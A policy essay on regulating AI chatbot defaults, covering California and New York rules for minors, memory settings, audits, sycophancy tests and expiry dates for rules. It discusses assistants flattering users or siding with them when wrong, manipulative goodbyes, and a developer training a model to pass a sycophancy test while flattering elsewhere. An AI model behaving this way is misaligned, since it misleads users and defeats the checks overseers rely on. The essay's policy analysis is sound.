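California changed a permanent rule quickly and without much evidence. On 10 September 2026, about eight months after the state's chatbot rules for minors, including the break reminders, took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law replacing them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law will by default limit children to one hour of chat per session and two hours a day from July 2027, and only a parent can change those limits. The new limits may be better, but eight months is little time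 to learn whether the reminders worked.

### Memory by default

An assistant that remembers its adult users is more convenient for them, and the month-long trials mostly found that memory made no difference to attachment. Turning memory off also takes little effort. This case resembles the 5% column of the example, so a company could leave memory on by default while it gathers evidence about longer use. In the EU, the company would also have to comply with the GDPR's rule on defaults.

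For two years, the company would keep a holdout group without memory, large enough to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations. It would also ask users whether they knew the assistant was remembering their conversations. If loneliness was higher with memory by at least that amount, or if more than a third of users did not know about the feature, the company would have to turn memory off and ask people whether they wanted it.

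If the company published nothing by the deadline, memory would be off by default. Users who liked it could turn it back on, so the company would bear most of the consequences of not publishing. An outside body should check the results.

California's law requires memory to be off for minors unless a parent changes the setting, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and over. New York's law bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal matters from any earlier session, or from more than twelve hours earlier, and parents cannot opt out.

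California's definition of memory excludes information that the company needs to keep the child safe. The New York text has no such exception, so a chatbot there apparently could not use a child's mention of suicidal thoughts from the day before. That is a good reason to review the clause early.

California also requires independent audits, the first by 2029. The audits mainly check whether a company has followed the rules, but they must also describe how it tested its safeguards. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in a letter with other business groups that there are too few AI auditors and that what counts as "severe" emotional harm is subjective. Both objections are reasonable. A published comparison between groups of users would answer part of the second, because an auditor can check a measured difference in loneliness more easily than whether harm is "severe."

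### Agreement with adult users

Banning agreeable assistants for adults would be hard to justify. The harm measured relative to a neutral model was small, and most people offered a choice of styles preferred the agreeable one. Nobody has clearly separated flattery from encouragement either. New York's law bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors without defining either term, while California's refers to excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Under either law, a company cannot easily tell whether saying "Great question!" is a violation.

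An official test would give companies and users a clearer measure. It could count how often a model sided with users who were in the wrong, as the study of Reddit disputes did, and companies would publish each new model's score.

A developer could game a test like this, as cigarette makers did with the smoking machine, by training its model to disagree in disputes that look like the test and flatter people everywhere else. The test should therefore expire after three years unless trials show that people who use models with better scores judge their own conduct more accurately, or make up more readily after a quarrel. Independent researchers would run the trials, and companies would have to give them access to the models. If nobody ran the trials, the test would expire and no company could advertise a pass or use it as a defence in court, so companies with good scores would have a reason to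 want the trials.

Another option is to make no rule in advance and let injured people sue. In a second model, which covers competing research paths, Gans finds that liability and other after-the-fact measures do better than advance restrictions in many cases. Liability suits someone who can show that an assistant's bad advice cost them money. It suits sycophancy less well, because no individual could prove that an assistant had made them slightly less satisfied with other people. Making no rule at all is the right choice for habits that users notice and companies can quickly fix, such as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins.

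### When a rule should not expire

Correcting a default later helps only if people can recover from the mistake in the meantime. California named its new law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law requires companies to have a crisis protocol for child users, and that requirement should stay in force even without trial results to support it.

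Trials are also worst at finding rare and severe harms. If a default seriously injured one user in 100,000, a trial with 20,000 people would probably find no cases, while a launch to 100 million would produce about 1,000. Learning through use would reveal the harm only after people had been injured. For such harms, anyone who wants to loosen a protection should have to show that doing so is safe.

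A determined critic could call almost any default irreversible, so legislators need a way to limit when that claim applies. They could ask whether a user who switched away after a year would be roughly back where they started. Someone who had grown used to a flattering assistant probably would be, but someone whose private messages had leaked would not. A model that people have downloaded is also a difficult case, because its maker can no longer change their copies.

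Expiry dates also work badly for protections that companies could wait out. If a ban on manipulative goodbyes expired after three years unless evidence of harm emerged, the company with the best data would gain by keeping it private, and it could lobby against the ban the whole time. Such protections should stay in force, with a scheduled review and a requirement that companies hand over data.

An expiry date works better on an exemption than on the rule itself, because the companies that benefit then have to argue for an extension. California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. Those companies probably include the makers of many companion apps, so legislators have reason to end the exemption sooner.
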